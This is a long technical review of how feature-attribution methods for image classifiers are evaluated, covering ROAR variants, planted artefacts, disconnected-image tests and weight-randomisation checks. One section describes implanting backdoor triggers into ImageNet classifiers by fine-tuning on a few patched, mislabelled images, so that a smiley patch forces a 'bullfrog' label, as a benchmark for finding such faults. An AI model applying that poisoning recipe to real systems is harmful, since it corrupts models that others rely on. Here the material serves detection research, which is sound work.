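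### Comparing the top and bottom of a ranking

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), changed the comparison. Their test, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of the same ranking:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels kept − accuracy with only the bottom k% kept

Both accuracies come from retrained networks. A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means the pixels the method ranks lowest are more useful for the task than those it ranks highest. Shah and colleagues tested plain gradients, ranking the pixels by gradient magnitude.

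The results varied with the model and dataset. Scores were positive at every level for a small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers. For a similar network trained on pictures of clothing, gradients were mostly no better than random. Scores were consistently negative, meaning worse than random, when k was under 40% for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. Results for three other networks were less clear. With 20% of the pixels kept, DenseNet121 scored about −5 percentage points, InceptionV3 about 2 and VGG11 about 1.

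Gradients did much better on models with adversarial training, in which a network trains on images slightly altered to make it fail. These models scored above random at every level below 100% on all four datasets. With 20% kept, the adversarially trained versions of DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11 all scored about 15 points. The attribution method was the same, so how a model is trained strongly affects whether its gradients pick out useful pixels.

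### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues think that standard gradients fail partly because they highlight places where the evidence could have been, as well as the place where it is. They call this feature leakage. To test the idea, they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains a square pattern that is the same for both labels. In each image, either block is equally likely to be on top.

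Standard networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks were relying on the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks, while the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

As a control, BlockMNIST-Top always places the digit in the upper block. On this dataset, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the digit. The null pattern had not changed, so its presence alone could not explain the earlier failure. The gradients had failed because the digit sometimes appeared in the null pattern's position in other images.

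The appendices to *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) describe the same leakage for integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion. In some of the ResNet18 examples, LRP highlighted only the null block, the opposite of a correct attribution.

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version. An input has d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed pattern. All the blocks contain a little noise, and the last d/2 never contain anything else. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. It states that there is a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes whose gradient has

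- the same size c > 0 in each of the first d/2 blocks, and
- size 0 in each of the last d/2 blocks.

The gradient therefore identifies where signals can occur in the dataset, but not where the signal is in a particular input. A linear model couldn't do better, because its gradient is the same for every input. The network in the theorem could do better in principle, and adversarially trained networks did in the accompanying experiment.

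However, the tie described in the theorem is not enough to produce a negative score. With ten blocks, the gradient spreads its weight evenly over the five possible locations of the signal. Picking one of those five finds the signal one time in five, compared with one in ten for a random choice among all the blocks. This form of leakage weakens a ranking without reversing it, so something else must push the ResNets' scores below zero.

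### The sign issue

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that ROAR is unfair to methods with signed scores. A positive score means that a pixel supports the predicted class, and a negative score that it counts against it. ROAR deletes pixels from the highest score down, so it deletes those with strongly negative scores last. These pixels can still be highly informative about the class, and the new network learns to use them.

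In an invented example, a red patch appears in all 100 photographs of one bird species and in 40 of the 100 photographs of another. A classifier treats the patch as evidence for the first species, so the patch gets positive scores in photographs of the first species and negative scores in photographs of the second.

1. Before any deletion, a photograph with a red patch shows the second species 40 times out of 140, or 29% of the time.
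2. ROAR deletes the patch from photographs of the first species, where its score is high.
3. The patch stays in the 40 photographs of the second species, where its score is negative.
4. A red patch now identifies the second species with certainty, and the retrained network can learn this.

The scores described the original classifier correctly, but deleting pixels in that order created a new clue. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that if a feature supports one class and also occurs in another, deleting features in order of signed scores increases the information the feature provides about the second class.

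Parts of the object itself can also get negative scores. Classifiers usually compute a total for each class and then convert the totals to probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a feature raises the total for class A from 1 to 2 and the total for class B from −1 to 1. The feature supports A, but it supports B more, so the probability of A drops from 0.88 to 0.73. A method that explains the probability correctly therefore gives the feature a negative score. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor.

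Their first remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores and delete the largest first, which removes pixels with strongly negative scores early. Squaring the scores produced the same ranking in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, and the sign argument explains why it helped.

### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

The second remedy is to keep the top-ranked pixels, delete the rest and retrain. High accuracy then indicates a good ranking. Hooker and colleagues tried this in an appendix, calling it keep-and-retrain, but thought it a weak test because most methods scored within a narrow range. Cai and colleagues, who call it KEAR, reply in the extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) that the earlier comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones. ROAR penalises only the signed scores for leaving pixels with negative scores in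 place, which made it look better than keep-and-retrain at telling methods apart.

Hooker and colleagues' results support the sign argument. Deleting the top 90% of pixels is the same as keeping the bottom 10%, so their experiment covers both ends of each ranking. The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained with 10% of the pixels left.

| Ranking | ImageNet, top 10% kept | ImageNet, bottom 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, bottom 10% kept |
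|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.79 | 65.94 | 44.81 | 44.33 |
| Gradients | 67.63 | 66.75 | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 | 62.59 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 53.38 | 10.41 | 55.03 | 9.23 |

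For the three basic methods, both ends of the ranking are more useful than random pixels. One would expect this if large scores of either sign mark informative pixels and the small scores in the middle mark uninformative ones. Integrated gradients therefore does worse than random on ROAR but far better than random on keep-and-retrain, with the same scores, images and architecture. The top end is slightly better than the bottom end in every case, by 0.65 to 2.83 points.

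The two successful methods show the opposite conflict on ImageNet. VarGrad was the best of these methods on ROAR, yet keeping only its top 10% of pixels gave 53.38% accuracy, lower than keeping random pixels. Accuracy still differs by 43 points between the two ends of its ranking, so the ranking clearly separates useful pixels from useless ones. Comparing the two ends is a more sensible test here than comparing either one with random pixels.

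Cai and colleagues found the same pattern for integrated gradients on smaller images. Retrained networks reached 97.02% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits and 79.54% on CIFAR-10 when only the 10% of pixels ranked lowest by the method were kept. They reached 98.99% and 83.86% with the 10% ranked highest, and 78.62% and 63.34% with random pixels.

### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Retraining is slow, so Cai and colleagues also developed versions that adjust the original network. KAFT, for "keep and fine-tune", continues training that network on altered images, using 20% of the training data. KAFT-C adjusts only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and uses 10% of the data. They estimate that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than full retraining.

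To combine the two remedies, they measured accuracy at nine levels of deletion, once keeping the pixels with the highest signed scores and once deleting the pixels with the largest absolute scores. Their summary score is the area between the two accuracy curves. It should be 0 for a random ranking, and higher is better.

| Network and images | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
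|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Integrated gradients scores clearly above random on the four convolutional networks, unlike on ROAR. On SwinT, a vision transformer, its score is weak but above random. Cai and colleagues suggest this may be because the gradient is nearly flat along most of the path from the baseline to the image, or because the effects of different features cancel out along the path. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², for example, integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0 at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the path raised the score on SwinT to 30.05.

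The score of −0.41 is best read as no better than random, but plain gradients scored much lower, at −5.02. That is below random, even in a test designed to remove the sign problem.

### Where the sign argument stops

Ignoring the sign explains the gain from squaring well, but that gain was small. Squaring moved the basic methods from below random to slightly above it, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad cut accuracy on ImageNet to around a sixth of the accuracy after random deletion. Both methods also average over noisy copies of the image, so ignoring the sign can't be the whole reason for their success.

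Signs also can't explain the negative DiffROAR scores, because Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. Pixels with strongly negative gradients were therefore near the top of the ranking, and the pixels at the bottom, which turned out to be more useful, all had gradients close to zero. They also tried signed gradients with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and these did better than unsigned ones when less than half of the pixels remained, whereas ignoring signs should have helped if they were the main problem.

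Cai and colleagues' results for SwinT are similar. When they deleted the half of the pixels with the largest absolute gradients, accuracy after fine-tuning the last layer was 49.23%, compared with 45.39% when they deleted a random half. Deleting the pixels with the largest absolute gradients reduced accuracy less than deleting random pixels at every deletion level from 20% up.

Saturation and feature leakage, both described earlier, might be responsible. A saturated network has small gradients for the features it relies on most, which could reverse a ranking, and feature leakage would add noise. No experiment described here has tested this explanation on the ResNets with negative scores.

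### Clues in the shape of the deleted area

The new network can also use the pattern of missing pixels to work out the answer. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method would mark the object for deletion. The new network could then classify the picture by which side the hole is on, so its accuracy would stay high and ROAR would give the method a very poor score.

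To measure how much the locations of deleted pixels reveal about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels a method had deleted. Networks trained on masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for networks trained on full images. The mask is easy to detect when the deleted pixels are filled with a constant colour. When Rong and colleagues instead filled them using neighbouring pixels, a network trained to spot the replaced pixels did much worse.

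This explanation doesn't depend on signs, and it also fits the edge filter. Both ends of the filter's ranking beat random pixels in the table above, and a mask made from edges would show the outline of the object. Clues like this raise accuracy in both tests, so they make a method look worse on ROAR and better on keep-and-retrain. The high keep-and-retrain scores for integrated gradients may therefore come partly from the masks. But the effect can't always be large. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tends to delete whole objects, and accuracy on ImageNet still fell to about 10%.

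Compact deletions have a separate advantage in ROAR. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two random controls, neither of which used information about the model, on the bird photograph dataset CUB-200. Retrained networks were 61.95% accurate when a random 90% of the pixels had been deleted one by one, but only 5.33% accurate when one random rectangle covering 90% of the image had been deleted. The scattered pixels that remain in the first case still show a coarse version of the whole picture, while a rectangle may hide the bird completely.

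Without retraining, scattered deletions did unusually heavy damage because they made images look strange. After retraining, they do unusually little damage, so randomly scattered pixels become an easy control to beat. The basic methods in Hooker and colleagues' study lost even to this control. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat it by a wide margin, but some of their advantage may come from the shape of their deletions, which were more concentrated. Hooker and colleagues did not compare them with random rectangles.

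Song and colleagues tested this by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring joins scattered pixels into blobs, and it can't add information about the model because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. A second smoothing filter improved the score in 74.

They also proved that a map can lose all its information about the model and score better. In their example, an input has two features, each the result of a coin flip, and the label equals the first feature. Half of the time the map correctly shows that the model relies on feature 1, and half of the time that it relies on feature 2. Deleting the highlighted feature leaves a retrained classifier at most 75% accurate. Replacing every map with one that always highlights feature 1 removes all the maps' information about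 the model, but it lowers the accuracy to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

Researchers still use ROAR to rank new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 30% with half of the pixels removed, further than any competing method. It concludes that the method is the most accurate at identifying the features essential to the model's decisions. Song and colleagues' results mean that lower ROAR accuracy is not enough to establish this, since smoother maps tend to score better anyway.

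### A retrained model is a different model

An attribution method explains one trained model, but ROAR measures the accuracy of other models. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than how well it explains the model. Hooker and colleagues recognise the difference, but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. A good ROAR result therefore supports a method, but a bad one is much weaker evidence against it, because the retrained model may have found other clues.

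Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR with an artificial dataset in which each data point has 16 features. All of them contain a shared noise term, and four also contain the signal that determines the label. They ranked the 12 features without signal first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Deleting features in this order quickly ruined the accuracy of a linear model that wasn't retrained, but when the model was retrained, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that retraining exposed a bad ranking that the ordinary deletion test had missed.

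But a linear model fitted to these data will generally use the 12 features, because they reveal the shared noise, which the model can then subtract from the four features that contain the signal. Deleting the 12 features from the original model's input therefore disrupts its calculation. This means the ranking isn't the worst possible guide to what this model relies on, even though it is the worst possible for locating the signal.

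Shah and colleagues' test has the same weakness. It assumes that a network retrained on altered images learns the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features, but say the test is inconclusive because of this assumption. They therefore built BlockMNIST, where the relevant features are known.

Fine-tuning keeps the tested model closer to the one explained than full retraining does, but it brings back some of the accuracy loss caused by unfamiliar inputs. With a random 90% of pixels deleted from CIFAR-10 images, full retraining gave 63.34% accuracy, fine-tuning gave 42.17%, and fine-tuning only the last layer gave 19.12%. The same information was available each time, but a network with most of its layers frozen couldn't adapt to the altered images. Much of the accuracy loss in KAFT-C therefore still comes from the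 network's unfamiliarity with those images.

Another approach is to train the model to handle deletions before explaining it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune a language model on texts with masked words so that masking no longer makes the input unusual. They can then run a deletion test on the model they are explaining, without retraining it. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes something similar for images, with masks that don't depend on the content or the class and so can't leak the label. These tests avoid the objection about retrained models, but they need a model trained to cope with missing inputs, so someone who wants to check explanations of an existing model would have to change it first.

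## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

In deletion tests, with or without retraining, experimenters infer what a model relies on from changes in its output or accuracy. They can instead set up the data or the model so that they know in advance what a correct attribution method should show. Some plant a feature the model has to use, like the digit in BlockMNIST, and check whether an attribution method finds it. Others scramble the model's weights and check whether the explanation changes, as it should if it describes what the model has learned.

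### Planted artefacts in bird photographs

Putting a watermark on every photograph of one class doesn't guarantee that a classifier will use it, because the original content may be enough to tell the classes apart. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which combined foreground objects with background scenes. That benchmark counts it as correct to give a high score to a foreground object correlated with the label, but a model could classify every image correctly from the background alone.

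Zhou and colleagues therefore first made the original content useless for predicting the label, by randomly relabelling photographs of two similar bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They then altered every positively labelled photograph in one of five ways: blurring the outer part, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a vertical stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or printing a small watermark. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%. More generally, if each label is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, such a model's expected accuracy is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

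They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate on the test photographs. Those networks must have been using the artefact. The score for an attribution method is the share of its attribution that falls in the altered region:

share = (sum of |score| inside the region) / (sum of |score| over the whole image)

A perfect method should score close to 100%. A random map's expected score equals the share of the image that the correct region covers, so it is 5% if the region covers 5% of the image. For photographs without a watermark, the correct region is the place where a watermark could have been, because its absence indicates the negative label.

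Zhou and colleagues tested five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP), and none came close to 100% consistently. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the activations of the network's last convolutional layer. LIME divides the image into segments and fits a simple linear model to how the network's output changes when some of them are missing. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image, which is clearly above random but only about halfway from random to perfect. Zhou and colleagues plot individual results for all five methods against the random score, but SHAP's is the only average they state. Their main conclusion is that the methods fall well short of 100%, not that they score below random.

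The artefact made a large difference. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied on it increasingly, but only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent rise. The methods also tended to find a watermark more easily than its absence, so an attribution map could mislead someone about why the model gave a negative answer.

Even a perfect method might not reach 100%, though. To detect that the centre of a photograph is too dark, a model may need to compare it with the surroundings. The surrounding pixels would then affect the output even though they contain no information about the label by themselves (statisticians call such features suppressor variables). This is less of a problem for watermarks, which a model can recognise without using the rest of the picture.

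Zhou and colleagues also planted features in text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, and in the first model they received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. This is a weak result, but it is about three standard errors above the 7.9% expected at random.

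In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. These received 12.0% of the attention, and the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6%, although each group made up only about 4% of the words. Attention was therefore higher on articles than on other words, but no higher on the informative ones. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review using only those words did much better on the original task, where nearly all of them selected articles almost perfectly.

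### Implanted triggers and the blank map

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults in ImageNet classifiers. They fine-tuned the networks on data in which one image in 3,000 contained a small patch and had a false label. After this training, a smiley emoji patch made the ResNet50 network label 95.8% of images "bullfrog". They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images containing such patches, for two networks. This task was easier than finding an unknown fault, because someone looking for one would not usually have images containing the patch that triggers it.

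The correct answer is a mask with the value 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. The project page for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* describes scoring each map by its average distance from this mask. By that measure, most of the methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but every method except occlusion nearly always scored worse than a blank map, which has the value 0 everywhere.

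Losing to a blank map sounds damning, but the distance measure makes a blank map hard to beat. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in images of 224 by 224, so they covered 8.2% of the area. A blank map is wrong by 1 on the patch and by 0 elsewhere, which gives it a distance of 0.082. Scores between −1 and 1 change the distance in two ways:

- A positive score inside the patch reduces the distance by the size of the score, and a negative score increases it.
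- Any score outside the patch, positive or negative, increases the distance by its size.

A map therefore scores better than the blank map only if the sum of its signed scores inside the patch exceeds the sum of the absolute scores outside. This requires more than half of the total attribution to fall on the patch, which covers 8.2% of the image. The table compares a few invented maps by Zhou and colleagues' share, the distance, and the pixel-by-pixel correlation with the mask.

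| Map | Share inside patch | Distance (lower is better) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | undefined | 0.082 | undefined |
| Random values from 0 to 1 | 8% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Whole patch at 1, plus an area 1.5 times as large elsewhere | 40% | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Half of the patch at +1, half at −1 | 100% | 0.082 | 0 |
| A single pixel inside the patch at 1 | 100% | just under 0.082 | 0.01 |

The third map marks the whole trigger and puts five times as much attribution there as a random map would, but it does worse than the blank map. The last map does better than the blank map by marking one pixel. Distance also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would make any of these maps nearly tie with the blank map, without changing the ranking of the pixels.

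So losing to a blank map is mostly a quirk of the measure and does not show that a method is unfaithful, let alone worse than random. It still means that less than half of the attribution was on the trigger or that the signs there were mixed. A method can meet the stricter standard, as occlusion did.

The final version of the study replaced distance with correlation, which is undefined for a blank map. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling beat it on average, but only modestly. The other ten of the 16 methods did not, whereas most methods had beaten it on distance. The difference makes sense because an edge detector marks outlines all over the picture, and distance penalises every one of them.

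Correlation can also be misleading when a method gives both positive and negative scores. In the fourth row of the table, all of the attribution is on the trigger, but the positive and negative scores cancel out, so the correlation is 0. Plain gradients may have done comparatively well because Captum, the software library that Casper and colleagues used, returns their absolute values by default, while integrated gradients and gradient times input keep their signs. Comparing the absolute values for every method would show how many really miss the trigger.

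Occlusion may also have had an advantage because it covers compact regions, and each trigger was a compact patch. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) also uses implanted triggers, and analyzes how to compare different kinds of methods consistently.

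### Pictures that cannot affect the output

A network trained on a planted feature probably uses it, but a test can also guarantee that some pixels have no effect. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) did this in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, using grids of four photographs. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own output, so any attribution for that output that falls on the other three photographs must be wrong. The score is the share of positive attribution in the correct photograph, and a uniform map scores 25%.

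Gradients, integrated gradients and similar methods scored close to 100%. They were almost certain to, since the gradient of an output with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and averages the results, did poorly. When a mask leaves both a relevant and an irrelevant pixel visible, both receive the same credit.

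When Rao and colleagues put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners of the grid, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one was connected to the output. Each channel in a convolutional layer responds to a certain pattern, such as a dog's ear. Grad-CAM calculates one weight for each channel by averaging its gradient over the whole grid, then applies that weight wherever the channel is active. If dogs' ears matter in the connected photograph, Grad-CAM therefore highlights ears in the disconnected one too. A map that splits its attribution evenly between the two photographs scores 50%, which is well above random even though half of the attribution is wrong. Layer-CAM, a variant that does not average the gradients, avoids this mistake.

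When Rao and colleagues instead ran an ordinary network on the whole grid, gradient-based scores for the input pixels were nearly as likely to be positive outside the correct photograph as inside it, so these methods did little better than random. Part of the reason was that the test counted only positive scores. Suppose the correct photograph contains 52 units of positive score and 48 of negative score, while each of the other three contains 48 positive and 52 negative. The correct photograph then has 52 of the 196 positive units, or 27%. If the map is blurred until only each photograph's net score remains, the correct one has +4 and the others have −4, so the correct photograph's share rises to 100%.

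In the experiment, blurring the maps from integrated gradients greatly improved their scores, and with a wide enough blur they beat Grad-CAM. Blurring also helped gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values passed between layers. Rao and colleagues think this recentring scrambles the signs that the blurring relies on. A method's maps can therefore look useless pixel by pixel and still contain information about larger regions.

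Whole-grid results are less certain than DiFull results because the network could use all four photographs. When two photographs show different breeds of dog, features of one may raise the score for the other. DiFull avoids this problem, but it can't show whether a method picks out the right pixels within the correct photograph.

### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues object that even a network with perfect accuracy may use only some of the features planted in the data. They trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge. An attribution method that credited only those objects would have been correct, but a benchmark based on the design of the data would have given it a lower score.

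This is why they set the weights of AttributionLab's networks by hand. In the main version, the network receives an image with patches of several colours and identifies the colour that covers the most pixels. It detects the colour (R, G, B) in a pixel with values (r, g, b) by calculating

C = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Each I equals 1 if its value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so three matches give 1 and two or fewer give 0. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore matters equally, contributing positively to its own colour and negatively to the others. One of the networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it is about as large as a small trained network.

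Zhang and colleagues graded each method on precision (the share of its attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (the share of the relevant area that it covers). They combined these in an F1 score with a pass mark of 0.5. The pass mark is not a random baseline, so failing it does not mean a method scored below random.

Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline and passed when the baseline matched the image's dark grey background. Background pixels don't differ from the grey baseline, so they get no attribution, but they differ slightly from the black one, so these irrelevant pixels can receive scores. Occlusion also needed the right colour to pass. LIME failed with one way of dividing the image into segments and passed with a better one.

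DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the test ignored the signs of its attributions but failed when the test included them. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The fourth map in the table of invented maps has the same fault. It would score perfectly on Zhou and colleagues' share but have zero correlation with the mask.

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct answer, they could also grade the deletion and insertion tests. They ranked the attribution methods by each test and by F1 score, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. They repeated this with a network that behaved erratically on unfamiliar colours and one that ignored them. Sensitivity-N, the third test, removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of those pixels' attribution scores.

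| Test | Erratic on unfamiliar colours | Ignores unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the erratic network, insertion ranked the methods no better than chance. In *Back to the Baseline*, insertion's rankings had changed less with the replacement value than those of any other test, so a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. Even without erratic behaviour, the agreement was far from perfect. But these figures come from one artificial task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones.

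### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues took the opposite approach and destroyed what a network had learned. They computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They continued layer by layer down to the input, comparing each new map with the original. A map that barely changes when the weights are randomised can't be explaining what the network learned. In another version of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

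On every network and dataset, guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when all of the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input passed or failed depending on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. After they randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in the maps, and the maps' rank correlation with the originals stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

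Suppose an image shows a white digit (pixel value 1) on a black background (pixel value 0) that fills 80% of the area. Gradient times input gives every background pixel a score of 0, whatever the gradient. If two networks have unrelated random gradients, their maps still have a rank correlation of about 0.98 when signs are ignored, because the image's black pixels produce zeros in the same places in both maps. When signs are included, the average correlation is 0.

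Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The networks had learned nothing useful about digits, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in each image. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

The structure of convolutional networks partly explains why edges appear in attribution maps even when the weights are random. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In an evenly coloured area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradients are all equal. The pattern of active units changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map.

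### Noise passes the test

The randomisation check has an unusual relationship to a random control. In the tests described earlier, random scores are something a good method should beat. Here they are almost unbeatable, because a map made of fresh noise each time looks nothing like the previous one. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved this for the structural similarity index, a common way of comparing images. For two maps A and B, the index contains the factor

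(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Independent noise has zero covariance, which makes this factor, and with it the whole index, close to zero. Gradients in deep networks also tend to look like noise, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation check with an occlusion test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For the occlusion test, they blurred small regions of each image in the order each attribution method ranked them. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did poorly on the randomisation check but clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the occlusion test.

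Even a perfect explanation should stay partly the same when the model's weights are randomised, because the lower layers keep their learned weights until the end of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whatever its weights. A faithful method should then give the lake a score near zero both before and after the later layers are randomised.

Strong signals also tend to remain strong when weights are randomised. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's. According to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one under random weights. Strongly activated areas in the lower layers will therefore usually stay prominent in an explanation. In some networks, skip connections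 also preserve signals by carrying values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should have remained similar too.

This explains why a sound method can show a moderate similarity score. It doesn't fully account for guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when no trained layers were left. Guided backpropagation might do well on occlusion tests because it outlines objects, and covering objects lowers the output of almost any classifier. Running an edge filter through the same occlusion test would help settle this, but Binder and colleagues compared only attribution methods.

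The result of the check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the correct object, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. Plain gradients passed too, so the check gave no reason to prefer either method. When an image contains only one object, a map of what the network uses may look the same as a map of what is in the picture.

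Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation has any effect on the explanation, not to rank methods. Some researchers still draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its saliency maps changed a lot after randomisation and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although pure noise would have given the same result.

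### Comparing trained and random weights in a route planner

Researchers can avoid the noise problem by measuring how much the highest-ranked parts of the input affect each network, instead of comparing the maps. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) does this for neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer after another. Afifi used gradients to find the customer ranked most important to each choice, altered that customer's data, and recorded how often the choice changed. Afifi ran the test on trained networks and on copies with random weights.

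| Network type | Choices changed, trained | Choices changed, random weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention network | 47% | 27% | about 1.7 |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% | about 4.2 |
| Graph network with specialised subnetworks | 47% | 14% | about 3.5 |

All three types passed, because altering the top customer had more effect in the trained networks than in the untrained ones. Afifi concludes from the standard attention network's lower ratio that part of its attribution comes from its architecture rather than from what it learned. The three types look almost equally good when only the trained versions are compared.

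The ratio also depends on how easily each network's choice changes. In the attention network with random weights, altering the top customer lowered the log-probability of the chosen action by only 0.01 on average, compared with 6.18 in the trained network. The options in the random network were probably almost tied, so tiny changes could flip the choice. A random ranking of customers in the same trained network would be a more direct control. Without one, the figures show that the trained and random networks differ, but not how much better than chance gradients are at finding the customers that matter.

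### Whether the results carry over to natural features

Planted features can reveal specific errors that the other tests can't. Grad-CAM's attribution to a disconnected photograph is wrong regardless of the replacement value or similarity measure. Scrambling the weights doesn't show which pixels are correct, but it works on ordinary networks trained on ordinary data. A clear failure on the scrambling test is informative, but a pass is weak evidence because noise also passes.

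A method's score on planted features may not predict how well it does on natural ones. Planted features tend to be compact, visible and decisive, whereas a classifier trained without them may combine many faint clues from all over an image. Casper and colleagues also implanted some more natural triggers, such as a fork that makes the network label a photograph as a cicada. These worked only 31% to 43% of the time, compared with at least 92% for the patches. The tests of attribution methods used only the patches, which had the clearest correct answer but were the least natural triggers.

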